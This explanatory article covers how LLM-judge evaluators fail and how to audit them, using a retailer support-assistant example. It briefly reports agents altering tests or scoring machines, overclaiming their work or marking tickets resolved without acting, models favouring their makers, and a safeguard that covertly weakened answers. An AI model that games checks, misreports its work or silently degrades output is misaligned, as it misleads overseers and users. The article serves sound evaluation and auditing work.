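# Evaluation systems that depend on external language models: how they fail and how to audit them

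## What a model-based evaluator is and when it depends on its target

A model-based evaluator is a testing system in which a language model grades the work of another AI system. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Companies use model-based evaluators to compare products and to decide whether a new version is ready for customers, and researchers use them to rank models. The method is often called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls it the dominant way of evaluating language models.

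The target is the system being evaluated. It may be a model alone, an agent (a model that takes actions with software tools) or a finished product. The evaluator is everything that turns the target's work into a score, including the test data and the machines. A judge is a language model inside the evaluator that grades or compares outputs, and evaluators often access it through another company's interface. A scorer is a program that computes a score by fixed rules, for instance by running tests on code or matching an answer against a stored one.

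An evaluator depends on its target in a harmful way when the target, or something they share, can change the score without changing the quality of the work. The judge and the target may come from the same developer and make the same mistakes. The target may be able to influence what the judge reads or the machine that runs the scorer, or it may have helped write the test.

### One answer, from question to release decision

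Suppose a retailer wants to put a new assistant in charge of customers' messages, and tests it along the lines of the refund example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models. One test case passes through the evaluator like this:

1. The test question arrives. A customer writes that a $60 kettle came cracked, for the second time, and demands the money back. In longer conversations another language model often plays the customer.
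2. The assistant answers. It looks up the refund policy, verifies the customer's identity, issues the refund and writes a reply. The transcript records its actions, the tools' outputs and, where available, its reasoning.
3. A scorer checks the facts. It looks in the retailer's database for a resolved ticket and a processed refund, and it counts the turns of the conversation, with ten as the limit.
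4. Software assembles the judge prompt. This text contains the conversation and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Anthropic's rubric asks whether the assistant showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and relied on the policy it had looked up.
5. The judge returns a verdict, here pass or fail, usually with a short explanation.
6. The evaluator combines the results. If both scorer and judge must agree to a pass, and 430 of 500 test cases pass, the assistant's score is 86%.
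7. The retailer decides. It compares the 86% with a threshold it set beforehand, or with the score of the assistant now in service.

The ride-hailing firm Lyft tests its customer-support agents with simulated users, LLM judges and explicit launch gates, its engineers say in a talk hosted by AI Engineer.

The scorer and the judge measure different things. If an assistant writes "I have refunded you" without issuing a refund, the database check catches the error, but a judge that reads only the reply cannot. The judge can assess whether the reply was clear or kind, which no database records.

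These seven steps don't establish that the judge's verdicts are right. To test them, the retailer needs reference labels, which are verdicts that come from humans or checkable facts. For example, experienced support staff might grade 200 of the conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The network is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union.

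### Why evaluators use judges

Fixed rules work well when a question has one short answer, but they fail on the kettle complaint, which could have hundreds of acceptable replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of model-based evaluation, started from this problem. Older metrics that count the words an answer shares with a reference answer were of no use for open-ended questions, and human graders were slow and expensive.

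MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. Six models answered them, and then GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, and 58 people, most of them graduate students, compared pairs of answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human grader in 85% of cases, while two humans agreed with each other in 81%. This result did much to win acceptance for model judges, but people who cite it tend to leave out its limits. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement was close to 100% when one model was much better than the other but fell to about 70% when the two were close, which is when a company most needs a judge. The study could not determine whether model judges favour their own answers.

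Judges have improved since 2023, but MT-Bench results hardly show it. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on it in March and April 2026 and found that they agreed with the human labels between 79% and 85% of the time, no more than GPT-4 did in 2023. On JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers, the same judges scored between 65% and 96%. Human preferences probably vary too much for MT-Bench to separate strong judges.

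The other reason is cost. Norman and colleagues recorded list prices from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At those prices, the input for grading 10,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each would cost between $3 and $100. A person who spent three minutes on each conversation would need 500 hours.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation tempts evaluators to measure qualities that a machine can easily score instead of the ones they care about. For example, a retailer might end up measuring politeness because the judge is good at scoring it.

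### Pairwise comparison, rubric grading and test-based scoring

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives one question and two answers, and picks the better answer or declares a tie. This method works well for detecting small differences between targets, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five assistants to 190 for twenty. Verdicts can also depend on the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their positions, the verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. To address this, they asked for a verdict in each order and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

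In rubric grading, the judge scores a single answer against written criteria. This scales better because each target needs only one pass through the questions, but the scores are harder to compare across time, since a different judge model may use the same scale differently. Judges may also not apply the rubric at all. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four judges rated answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The five ratings left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini, and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. An auditor can learn from a sensible rubric what the evaluator's designers wanted, but still has to check how the judge used it. Anthropic recommends grading each criterion in a separate call to the judge, and letting the judge return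 "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

Either method can include a reference solution in the prompt. In a small test on ten maths questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution. GPT-4 had written the reference solution itself before seeing the answers, so it could solve the problems but was misled by the wrong answers in the ordinary prompt.

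Test-based scoring needs no judge. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, takes real bug reports from public software projects and runs the project's tests on the agent's repair. The repair passes if it makes the failing tests succeed and breaks none of the others. These scorers cost little to run, are easy to inspect, and normally return the same result every time, but that result can be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. One fault was a rule that rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic staff fixed the grading and made the software around the model less restrictive, the score was 95%. A scorer without a judge is also not necessarily independent of the agent it tests, because an agent working on the same machine may be able to alter the tests.

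### Consistency, accuracy and independence

People who vouch for an evaluator often offer evidence of one property as if it covered three.

Consistency means that the evaluator returns the same verdict when it grades the same output again. Accuracy means that its verdicts match the truth, or the best reference labels available. Independence means that its chance of passing a bad answer or failing a good one doesn't depend on which target produced the answer.

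Consistency is the easiest property to demonstrate, because it needs no reference labels, but it proves the least. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was the most consistent of the judges they tested for consistency, with a repeat reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But its verdicts depended heavily on answer position, with one position's share of wins 19 percentage points away from an even split. Its agreement with the correct labels on JudgeBench was 0.289, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

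*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) breaks reliability into separate measurements, including accuracy, robustness to bias and how often different judges err on the same items. The last of these matters when several judges vote. A judge must also be independent of its target, even when it is the only judge.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a hypothetical search evaluator that depends entirely on one of the systems it scores. The evaluator defines the relevant documents as the top 20 returned by BM25, a classic method for ranking documents by keywords. BM25 then gets a perfect score, and any better search engine loses marks wherever it disagrees with BM25.

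Financial auditors have rules against a similar arrangement. The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) defines a self-review threat as the danger that accountants will not properly evaluate their own or their firm's earlier work when relying on it for a current judgment. The American counterpart, AICPA's *Code of Professional Conduct* (2026), gives the example of an accountant who also does the client's bookkeeping. With language models, the danger comes more from shared blind spots than from loyalty, because a model that fails to detect a mistake while writing may also fail to detect it while grading.

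### A judge that is consistent, accurate and unfair

Suppose the retailer puts the same 100 questions to two candidates, Assistant A and Assistant B. Support staff read all 200 answers and find that each assistant gave 70 good answers and 30 bad ones. The judge then grades the answers twice and gives the same verdicts both times. 90% of those verdicts are correct.

| | Good answers, according to staff | Bad answers the judge passed | Good answers the judge failed | Judge's accuracy | Pass rate from the judge |
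|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 70 | 10 | 0 | 90% | 80% |
| Assistant B | 70 | 0 | 10 | 90% | 60% |

The assistants are equally good, but the judge scores A 20 points higher than B. The usual checks would not reveal this error, because repeat runs match, the judge is 90% accurate on both assistants, and the average pass rate across the two, 70%, is correct. The error appears only when someone sorts the judge's mistakes by target and by direction. The judge passed a third of A's bad answers and none of B's. Perhaps the judge mistakes A's confident style for competence, or A and the judge make the same mistake about the refund policy.

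By contrast, a judge that errs at random on one answer in ten, whoever wrote it, gives an assistant with a true pass rate of q a score of 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), or 0.1 + 0.8q. True rates of 80% and 70% become scores of 74% and 66%. The gap shrinks from ten points to eight, but the better assistant still scores higher. In a small test, chance may reverse the order, but the retailer can reduce that risk by asking more questions.

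Asking more questions does not correct the error of the judge in the table. Increasing the number of questions per assistant from 100 to 10,000 reduces the standard error of the gap (the typical size of the chance variation) from about 6 points to about 0.6. The false lead of 20 points remains, so the larger test would only make the retailer more confident in the wrong ranking.

A ranking's stability is poor evidence that it is sound. Feuer and colleagues studied Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark that converts judges' verdicts into chess-style ratings. Its rankings looked almost perfectly stable, even though the rubric left much of the variation in the verdicts unexplained.

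Using one judge for every target does not solve the problem either, since both assistants in the table had the same judge and rubric. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is still right to ask for the same rubrics and graders throughout a comparison, because otherwise a difference in scores might come from a difference in graders.

The judge's leniency can distort a release decision even when there is only one candidate. If the retailer's threshold is 75%, Assistant A clears it with a true pass rate of 70%. If the judge were equally lenient towards every assistant, the retailer could measure the leniency once and correct for it from then on. But when the leniency depends on the target, a correction based on last year's assistant may be wrong for this year's. *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* concludes that a judge's score counts as a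 measurement only for the class of systems on which someone has verified independence. A new assistant from a different developer, or one tuned with the judge's help, may fall outside that class. If it does, the retailer needs new reference labels for that assistant's own answers.

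## Listing the dependencies and deciding which are warning signs

An audit begins with a list of everything the evaluator needs to produce the score. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026), a study of benchmarks for coding agents, treats each such dependency as a path from the agent's work to its score. It reports that agents have already used every path it describes.

To find the dependencies, the auditor can pick one test case and work backwards from the final number, writing down at each step what the evaluator read, which program or model it called, which machine it ran on, and who could change any of these. The auditor then lists what existed before the test began, such as the rubric, the reference answers and both models' training data, because the log of a test run does not record where they came from. The list also includes the rules for handling verdicts.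 *Who Judges the Judges?*, a 2026 benchmark of Chinese safety questions, attributes a judge's score partly to the prompt template and the policy for disputed outputs, so it does not treat any score as a property of the target alone.

The result is a dependency register, a table with one row for each dependency.

### Eight kinds of dependency

The judge and the target may be the same model or belong to the same family. The auditor may not be able to tell from a product's name which model the product runs on, so they need the exact model names and versions from the supplier.

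Two models from different companies can still be related through their training data, so a different company name is weak evidence of independence. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) trained the small Brazilian Portuguese model in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* partly on data made with Claude, and they also used Claude to judge its answers. Favouritism that arises this way is called preference leakage, and it may vary with how closely the two models are related. Some links are hard to trace. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models from six families in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*. The more two models failed together on easy questions, the more one tended to endorse the other's wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5.

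The target's developer may have used the judge to pick training examples, rank draft answers or choose between versions. This often produces a better system, and *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* acknowledges that human graders see the improvement too. But as more developers do this, the judge's ranking increasingly favors systems that are close to the judge.

The judge's verdict also depends on the text it reads. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had judges rate the same answer with and without the messages that other agents had sent while the target was working. The ratings changed in opposite directions for different judges. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026), judges had to find faulty steps in records of agents' work. When the record left out the agent's tool calls, Claude Opus 5 consistently flagged 2 of 30 faulty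 steps, and it flagged 20 once the researchers restored the calls. The number GPT-5.6-terra flagged fell from 22 to 19. Neither judge's responses identified the missing calls, so the auditor has to compare the judge's input with the original transcript.

The scoring environment is a dependency whenever the target can access it. To grade a coding agent, the evaluator usually has to run the agent's code, and that code may be able to alter the tests, the tools they use or the reports they produce.

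Agents also write records that evaluators later treat as facts, such as status fields, logs and summaries of completed work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) shows how to avoid relying on these records. The researchers used each transcript to compute which files and lines the agent had covered. They used a judge only for the 774 runs with incomplete coverage, to decide whether the agent's report admitted the gap, left it out or claimed full coverage.

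The target may have helped to make the test questions, reference answers or scoring code, or a model may have approved material that it helped to produce. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports an example from its own benchmark, which measures whether judges change their verdicts when the instructions are reworded. Model checkers unanimously confirmed that the paired instructions meant the same thing, but they had consulted the program that generated the pairs instead of judging the pairs themselves. The researchers called the check circular and discarded it.

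The last kind of dependency is the outside provider that runs the judge. It may update the model, suffer an outage, block some requests or have a commercial interest in the result. A useful minimum is to record both the model name the evaluator requested and the one the provider returned. *REACT* (2026), a study of controlling models' reasoning, recorded both, and its requests for "gpt-4o-mini" returned a specific dated version.

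### When the judge refuses to grade

Safety tests contain harmful content, which a judge model may refuse to score. Menezes and colleagues found that Claude refused to score two of the six safety questions in a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, regardless of the target model's answer. Their software averaged the remaining four, and nobody had noticed the same gap in eight earlier reports. Because Claude refused the same two questions for all six models, the models were still compared on the same questions, but on four instead of the six that readers would have assumed.

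Refusal rates vary greatly between judges. Of the 25 that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested, a Claude Sonnet model refused 24.7% of the items about medical search results, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and the other 23 refused none. Refusals are also easy to miss. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refusal arrives as a successful response with a field that gives the reason for stopping, so software that looks only for error messages won't count it.

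Suppose 40 of the retailer's 500 test conversations contain harmful content. Some customers threaten a shop worker, and others ask which cleaning products make a toxic gas. The judge refuses to grade any of the 40. Of the other 460 conversations, 410 pass. Support staff then grade the 40 by hand and pass 20 of them.

| Treatment of the 40 refused conversations | Calculation | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
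| Drop them | 410 / 460 | 89.1% |
| Count them all as failures | 410 / 500 | 82.0% |
| Count them all as passes | 450 / 500 | 90.0% |
| Use the staff's grades | 430 / 500 | 86.0% |

If the retailer requires 88% for a launch, dropping the refused conversations turns a fail into a pass. Without the staff's grades, the retailer would know only that the rate lies between 82% and 90%, so it could not tell whether the system passed.

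A judge's refusals do more damage when they depend on the answer being graded. Suppose an assistant gives safe replies to 80 of 100 dangerous questions and harmful instructions in response to the other 20. If the judge refuses to grade the harmful instructions and passes everything else, the assistant scores 100%, possibly higher than a more cautious assistant, because its worst answers are left out of the average.

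Verdicts also go missing for more mundane reasons, which can depend on the target too. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a test of judges that grade agents' use of tools, about 3.3% of the judge calls in the main experiment had no verdict even after two retries, and the researchers excluded those calls. The missing verdicts were on the longest outputs from GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B, which came close to some judges' length limits. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, reports that a Qwen judge left 25 instruction-following scores blank, 19 of them on responses from a Qwen model. Running the judge again left the same scores blank.

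Evaluators therefore need to record and count verdicts, refusals and unreadable outputs separately for each target. Bellibatlu and colleagues recompute comparisons on the items that every judge answered, and also publish a figure that treats every refusal as a disagreement. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which counts every invalid output as an error and never repairs it. That rule is fair when the judge is being tested, but applying it to a target's score would penalise the target for the judge's failure.

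A related error occurs when the provider blocks the model being tested instead of the judge. According to *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, a refused task typically scores zero and looks the same as a real failure. The software can raise an error on refusals, and it has a separate setting for the judge.

Switching to another judge when the first refuses fills in the missing grades but changes the measurement. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, could not use GPT-5.5 to grade his baseline medical conversations because OpenAI's moderation system rejected every request. He used GPT-4.1-mini instead, and warned readers that the baseline scores were no longer a matched pair with those from his main test. Anthropic's interface can switch automatically, sending a request to Claude Opus 4.8 when Claude Fable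 5 declines it. Claude Opus 4.8 then grades the sensitive answers while Claude Fable 5 grades the rest. Developers have to turn this feature on, and each response names the model that answered, so an auditor can count the switches.

### The provider's own interests

A provider's model may be used to grade a competitor's product or the provider's own. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict using its models to develop competing ones, and one category of refusal enforces that restriction. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger these refusals. A company that uses Claude to grade an AI research agent could therefore get refusals instead of verdicts because of the agent's subject.

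For a short time in June 2026, a model's safeguard could have interfered with evaluations without their operators noticing. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model launched with a safeguard that weakened its answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, the company apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Goldman reports no evaluation that went wrong because of it, but counting refusals would not have detected it, since the model still answered.

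Models may also treat their makers gently even without a filter, though the evidence is mixed. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Some companies' models played down their maker's controversies, and others did not. In one experiment from *Value Leakage* (2026), models responded to a post that tagged an AI company by estimating the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2% higher when the post tagged Anthropic. GPT-5.5's estimate did not change for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower for Google. Neither experiment involved grading answers, so the results are a reason to test a judge but can't be used to correct its scores.

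### Three questions for each row

A long register needs sorting, because nobody can test every dependency at once. The auditor can ask three questions about each:

1. Can the target or its developer change it? This includes indirect influence, such as having trained the judge, having written a test question or producing text that triggers a filter.
2. Would the resulting errors favour the target? In a comparison, an error that hurts one target helps its rivals, so the auditor asks this for each target separately.
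3. Would an existing check reveal them? A check counts only if someone runs it on this target's outputs and it is capable of failing.

A dependency is a risk indicator when the answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no. If nobody can answer one of them, the auditor assumes the worrying answer until there is evidence.

If a provider's outage is random, the target can't influence it, and the evaluator only needs to rerun the missing cases. But if the judge times out on long answers, a developer can affect which verdicts are missing by changing the length of the answers. The outage becomes a risk indicator if the long answers tend to be the bad ones and nobody counts the missing verdicts.

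This is a working rule, not an established standard. It can miss a judge that happens to make the same mistakes as an unrelated target, which only a comparison with reference labels would detect. It also produces false alarms, so a risk indicator is a reason to test for bias, not proof of it. In the *Value Leakage* experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each responded to a post that tagged the model's own maker, and one estimate rose, one fell and one did not change.

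### Dependencies that are usually harmless

A judge model is rarely a warning sign if it is open-weight, its version is fixed, and it comes from a different family than the models under test. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run a copy, so no provider can update it or block requests halfway through an evaluation. *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), which presents a system for analysing the security of mobile networks, used the open-weight model Gemma 4 as its judge, partly because it came from outside the family of the models under test. Two Qwen models then scored the same answers as a cross-check.

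Such a judge becomes a risk if the target's developer trains on its outputs or tunes against it. Open weights make this easier, because the developer can query a private copy as often as it likes and no provider has a record. The judge and the target may also share more of their lineage than their names suggest.

The other common case is a deterministic checker on a separate machine. Houlamy and colleagues built a framework that runs the agent's code in one environment, while a trusted program in another holds the expected answers and checks the outputs against them. They converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, and the new verdicts matched the original graders' on 98.7% of attempts, so separating the checker need not change what a benchmark measures. But separation offers little protection if the target wrote the tests, the expected answers leak, or the checker accepts the agent's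 own report of success.

Independence doesn't make a checker accurate either. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a fixed-phrase search labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A Claude judge, unrelated to the five models under test, agreed closely with human labels.

### The support assistant's register

Suppose a supplier built the retailer's assistant on a small model whose developer also makes the judge. The supplier trained the assistant partly on replies written by the judge, then used the retailer's rubric and judge to choose the best of 12 versions. An earlier version of the assistant drafted 150 of the 500 test messages. The scorer runs on a separate machine. It checks the payment system for the refund and each ticket for a "resolved" mark, which the assistant itself adds.

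The third column of the register below answers the three questions in order. High severity means the error could reverse the launch decision by itself. Medium means it could do so only in combination with other errors, and low means it probably could not. These ratings are the auditor's judgement before any testing.

| Dependency | Evidence needed | Target can change it / errors favour target / check exists | Severity | Next test |
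|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and assistant share a developer | Exact model names and versions | Yes / unknown / no | High | Staff and a judge from another developer grade the same 200 conversations |
| Assistant learned from the judge's replies | Supplier's list of training data, including synthetic data | Yes / unknown / no | Medium | Compare the judge's errors on this assistant and on one without such training |
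| Supplier chose the version with the judge | Selection records; list of people with access to the rubric | Yes / yes / no | High | Staff grade new conversations from the first and the chosen version |
| Judge reads the assistant's claims about its own work | Saved judge prompts beside the full transcripts | Yes / yes / no | Medium | Grade the same conversations with and without those claims; look for missing tool calls |
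| Scorer runs on a separate machine | Account permissions and network settings | No / yes / yes | Low | Try to alter the scorer from the assistant's account |
| Assistant marks tickets "resolved" | List of which system writes each field | Yes / yes / only for refunds | High | Compare each mark with the actions in the transcript |
| Earlier version drafted 150 messages | Author and date of every test message | Yes / unknown / no | Medium | Compare results on the 150 and the other 350, for this assistant and an unrelated one |
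| Provider filters the judge's input | Returned model name, refusals and errors for every case | Yes / unknown / no | High | Staff grade the 40 refused conversations |

Seven of the eight rows are risk indicators. The eighth, the scorer's machine, is not one if the permissions are what the retailer believes they are. It stays in the register because a new permission could make it one.

The refused conversations are a sensible place to start, because staff can grade all 40 in two hours at three minutes each, and the result may settle whether the assistant reaches 88%. Checking the "resolved" marks is also quick, since a program can find tickets that the assistant closed without taking any action. The three rows about the judge's relationship to the assistant take more work to test because they need human grades for many more conversations. The retailer can test all three with one sample of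 conversations if it includes answers from the earlier version and from an unrelated assistant.

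## Measuring the judge's errors against human labels

Most of the tests in the retailer's register need reference labels.

### Drawing the sample and labelling it

The conversations should come from real use, because a judge that does well on tidy test questions may do badly on the messages customers send. The retailer could draw 200 opening messages from last month's traffic and have three assistants answer each one: the new assistant, its earlier version and an assistant from an unrelated developer. Since all three answer the same messages, any difference in the judge's errors between assistants can't come from the messages.

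A random sample may contain too few difficult cases to measure the judge's errors on them. The retailer can instead sample 100 routine conversations and 100 about disputed refunds, and report the judge's errors on each group. If disputed refunds make up only 10% of real traffic, each routine conversation has to count nine times as much as each disputed one in any overall error rate.

Two staff members then grade every answer independently. They need the full transcript and the refund record, but should not see the assistant's name, the judge's verdict or each other's grades. A third person settles disagreements, and the retailer keeps both the original and the settled grades. At three minutes an answer, grading all 600 answers twice takes 60 hours.

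Using a model to produce some of the labels saves work but makes it harder to tell how well the judge agrees with humans. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges on 54 code-quality cases, but human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is between models, which the paper calls a real weakness.

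Another shortcut is to have people label only the cases where the judge seems unsure. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing such cases, which is a sensible way to find and correct wrong verdicts. But the chosen cases are not a random sample, so the judge's error rate on them is a poor estimate of its overall error rate.

### Two error rates and the labels they need

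The false-pass rate is the share of bad answers the judge passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of good answers it fails. Suppose staff find that 140 of the new assistant's 200 answers are good and 60 are bad. The judge passes 12 of the bad answers, so its false-pass rate is 20%, and fails 14 of the good ones, so its false-fail rate is 10%.

Both figures are estimates from small samples. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated with Wilson's method, are 6% to 16% for the false-fail rate and 12% to 32% for the false-pass rate. The second interval is wider because the false-pass rate is measured only on bad answers, and there were just 60 of them. A good assistant produces few bad answers, so staff must grade many conversations to collect enough. The table shows roughly how many if the false-pass rate is about 20%.

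| Margin of error on the false-pass rate | Bad answers needed | Conversations to grade if 30% are bad | Conversations to grade if 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 62 | 207 | 620 |
| ±5 points | 246 | 820 | 2,460 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 2,277 | 6,830 |

These numbers apply to each target separately. Finding no errors in a small sample is also weak evidence. If the judge rejects all 30 bad answers in a sample, its true false-pass rate could still be about 10%.

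Reviewing only the answers that the judge passed takes less work, but it measures the share of passes that are wrong rather than the share of bad answers that the judge accepts. In the example, the judge passed 138 answers, of which 12 were bad, so a reviewer would find that 9% of the passes were wrong. That figure would fall if the assistant produced fewer bad answers, even if the judge still accepted one in five of them.

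### Agreement beyond chance

Many evaluators instead report only the share of items on which the judge and the humans agree. Suppose the judge and the humans each pass 160 of 200 answers (80%) and agree on 170 (85%). Two graders who each passed 80% of answers at random would both pass an answer 64% of the time and both fail it 4% of the time, so they would agree on 68% of answers by chance.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of how far the actual agreement exceeds this baseline, as a share of the largest possible excess:

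kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The error rates show why 0.53 is the less misleading figure. The judge and the staff disagree on 30 answers. Because both passed the same number of answers, the judge passed 15 that staff failed and failed 15 that staff passed. Staff failed only 40 answers, so the judge's false-pass rate is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%.

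Kappa depends on the share of good answers as well as on the judge's error rates. If 95% of answers were good and the judge's two error rates stayed the same, raw agreement would rise to 89% and kappa would fall to 0.32. An auditor should therefore not compare kappas from different datasets as if they measured only the judge.

Norman and colleagues analyzed about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that kappa was lower than raw agreement for every judge on every benchmark. The average gap was 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench, which consists of pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. They recommend using kappa, or a similar chance-corrected measure, as the main reliability figure.

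Chance agreement can explain only a small part of the gap on MT-Bench between 85% raw agreement and a kappa of about 0.48, although the paper reporting both figures attributes the gap to it. The paper puts chance agreement at about a third because there are three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie), but 85% raw agreement would then give a kappa of 0.78. Ties probably account for the rest of the gap, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie and the kappa appears to include them. The original MT-Bench study supports this explanation. GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time when ties counted, which gives a kappa of 0.49 with the same correction for chance. Before comparing two agreement figures, an auditor should therefore check that both cover the same items.

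The retailer still needs its own labels even if a judge does well on a public benchmark, because a judge's rank can differ widely between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench.

Like overall accuracy, raw agreement and kappa don't show which target benefits from the errors. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with 85% agreement can shift each target's score by as much as 15 points in either direction, and so reverse the order of two targets up to 30 points apart. Leading models usually differ by a few points, so guaranteeing the right order without further evidence would require more than 99% agreement on every target.

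### Altered answers and ignored rubrics

When bad answers are rare, an evaluator can create some. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents free software from RAND, an American research organisation, that does this automatically. The software has a language model rewrite real outputs in ways that should or should not change the verdict. One test turns a good answer into one that clearly breaks the rubric. Others change only the spacing, wording or length, and another submits the same answer again. For agents, the software edits individual messages in a transcript to add or remove a violation. People can accept, correct or reject each altered case before the judges grade it.

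The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on four benchmarks. For the agent tests, they replaced Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.5 because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score. No judge was consistently reliable. On HarmBench, which covers harmful content, the judges gave the expected verdict in 72% of cases after a paraphrase, but in only 50% to 62% after changes to blank lines, spaces or indentation. On FORTRESS, which covers security threats, they did so in 58% of cases after a paraphrase and 73% to 83% after layout changes.

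The judges made different kinds of errors in the agent tests. Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 transcripts with inserted violations and GPT-4o missed 2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged 4 of 16 corrected transcripts. These samples are too small to rank the judges, because the 95% intervals for the miss rate are 14% to 56% for Opus and 3% to 36% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o, which tied for the best overall result, had also edited the transcripts. The study doesn't test whether editing them helped it judge them, but an auditor would list this dependency.

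The retailer could use the same idea by taking 60 good answers and changing the refund amount or the stated policy in each, so that the correct verdict is known in advance. The false-pass rate on these answers may differ from the rate on natural mistakes, which can be harder to detect.

Staff labels can also show whether the judge follows its rubric. Feuer and colleagues tested this without human labels by trying to predict each judge's overall verdicts from its ratings on five criteria, first with a weighted sum and then with a formula that also let the criteria interact. They found that the verdicts often departed from the ratings. Most pairs of criteria also ranked the targets almost identically, with correlations above 0.93, so the five ratings carried little more information than one.

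A judge that works properly could also produce both results. The judges were instructed to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question, which a fixed formula can't capture, and a better model may be better on every criterion. The judges were also older models. The retailer can distinguish between these explanations by having staff rate empathy, clarity and use of policy separately. If the staff's ratings differ across criteria and the judge's don't, the judge isn't applying the rubric.

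A finer grading scale does not necessarily give more information. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10, but comparison with human scores showed that its grades distinguished only three levels of quality. In such a case, a pass or fail verdict loses little information and makes error rates easy to compute.

### Correcting a pass rate for known errors

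An evaluator that knows the judge's error rates can correct the pass rate. The formulas use the complements of those rates, which are sensitivity (the share of good answers that the judge passes) and specificity (the share of bad answers that it fails).

The judge's passes consist of good answers it accepted and bad answers it let through:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

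Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. If sensitivity is 0.9, specificity is 0.8 and the judge passes 62% of answers, the true rate is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), which is 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%.

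The denominator, known as Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. Dividing by a small J magnifies every error in the numerator, so the correction becomes useless as J approaches 0.

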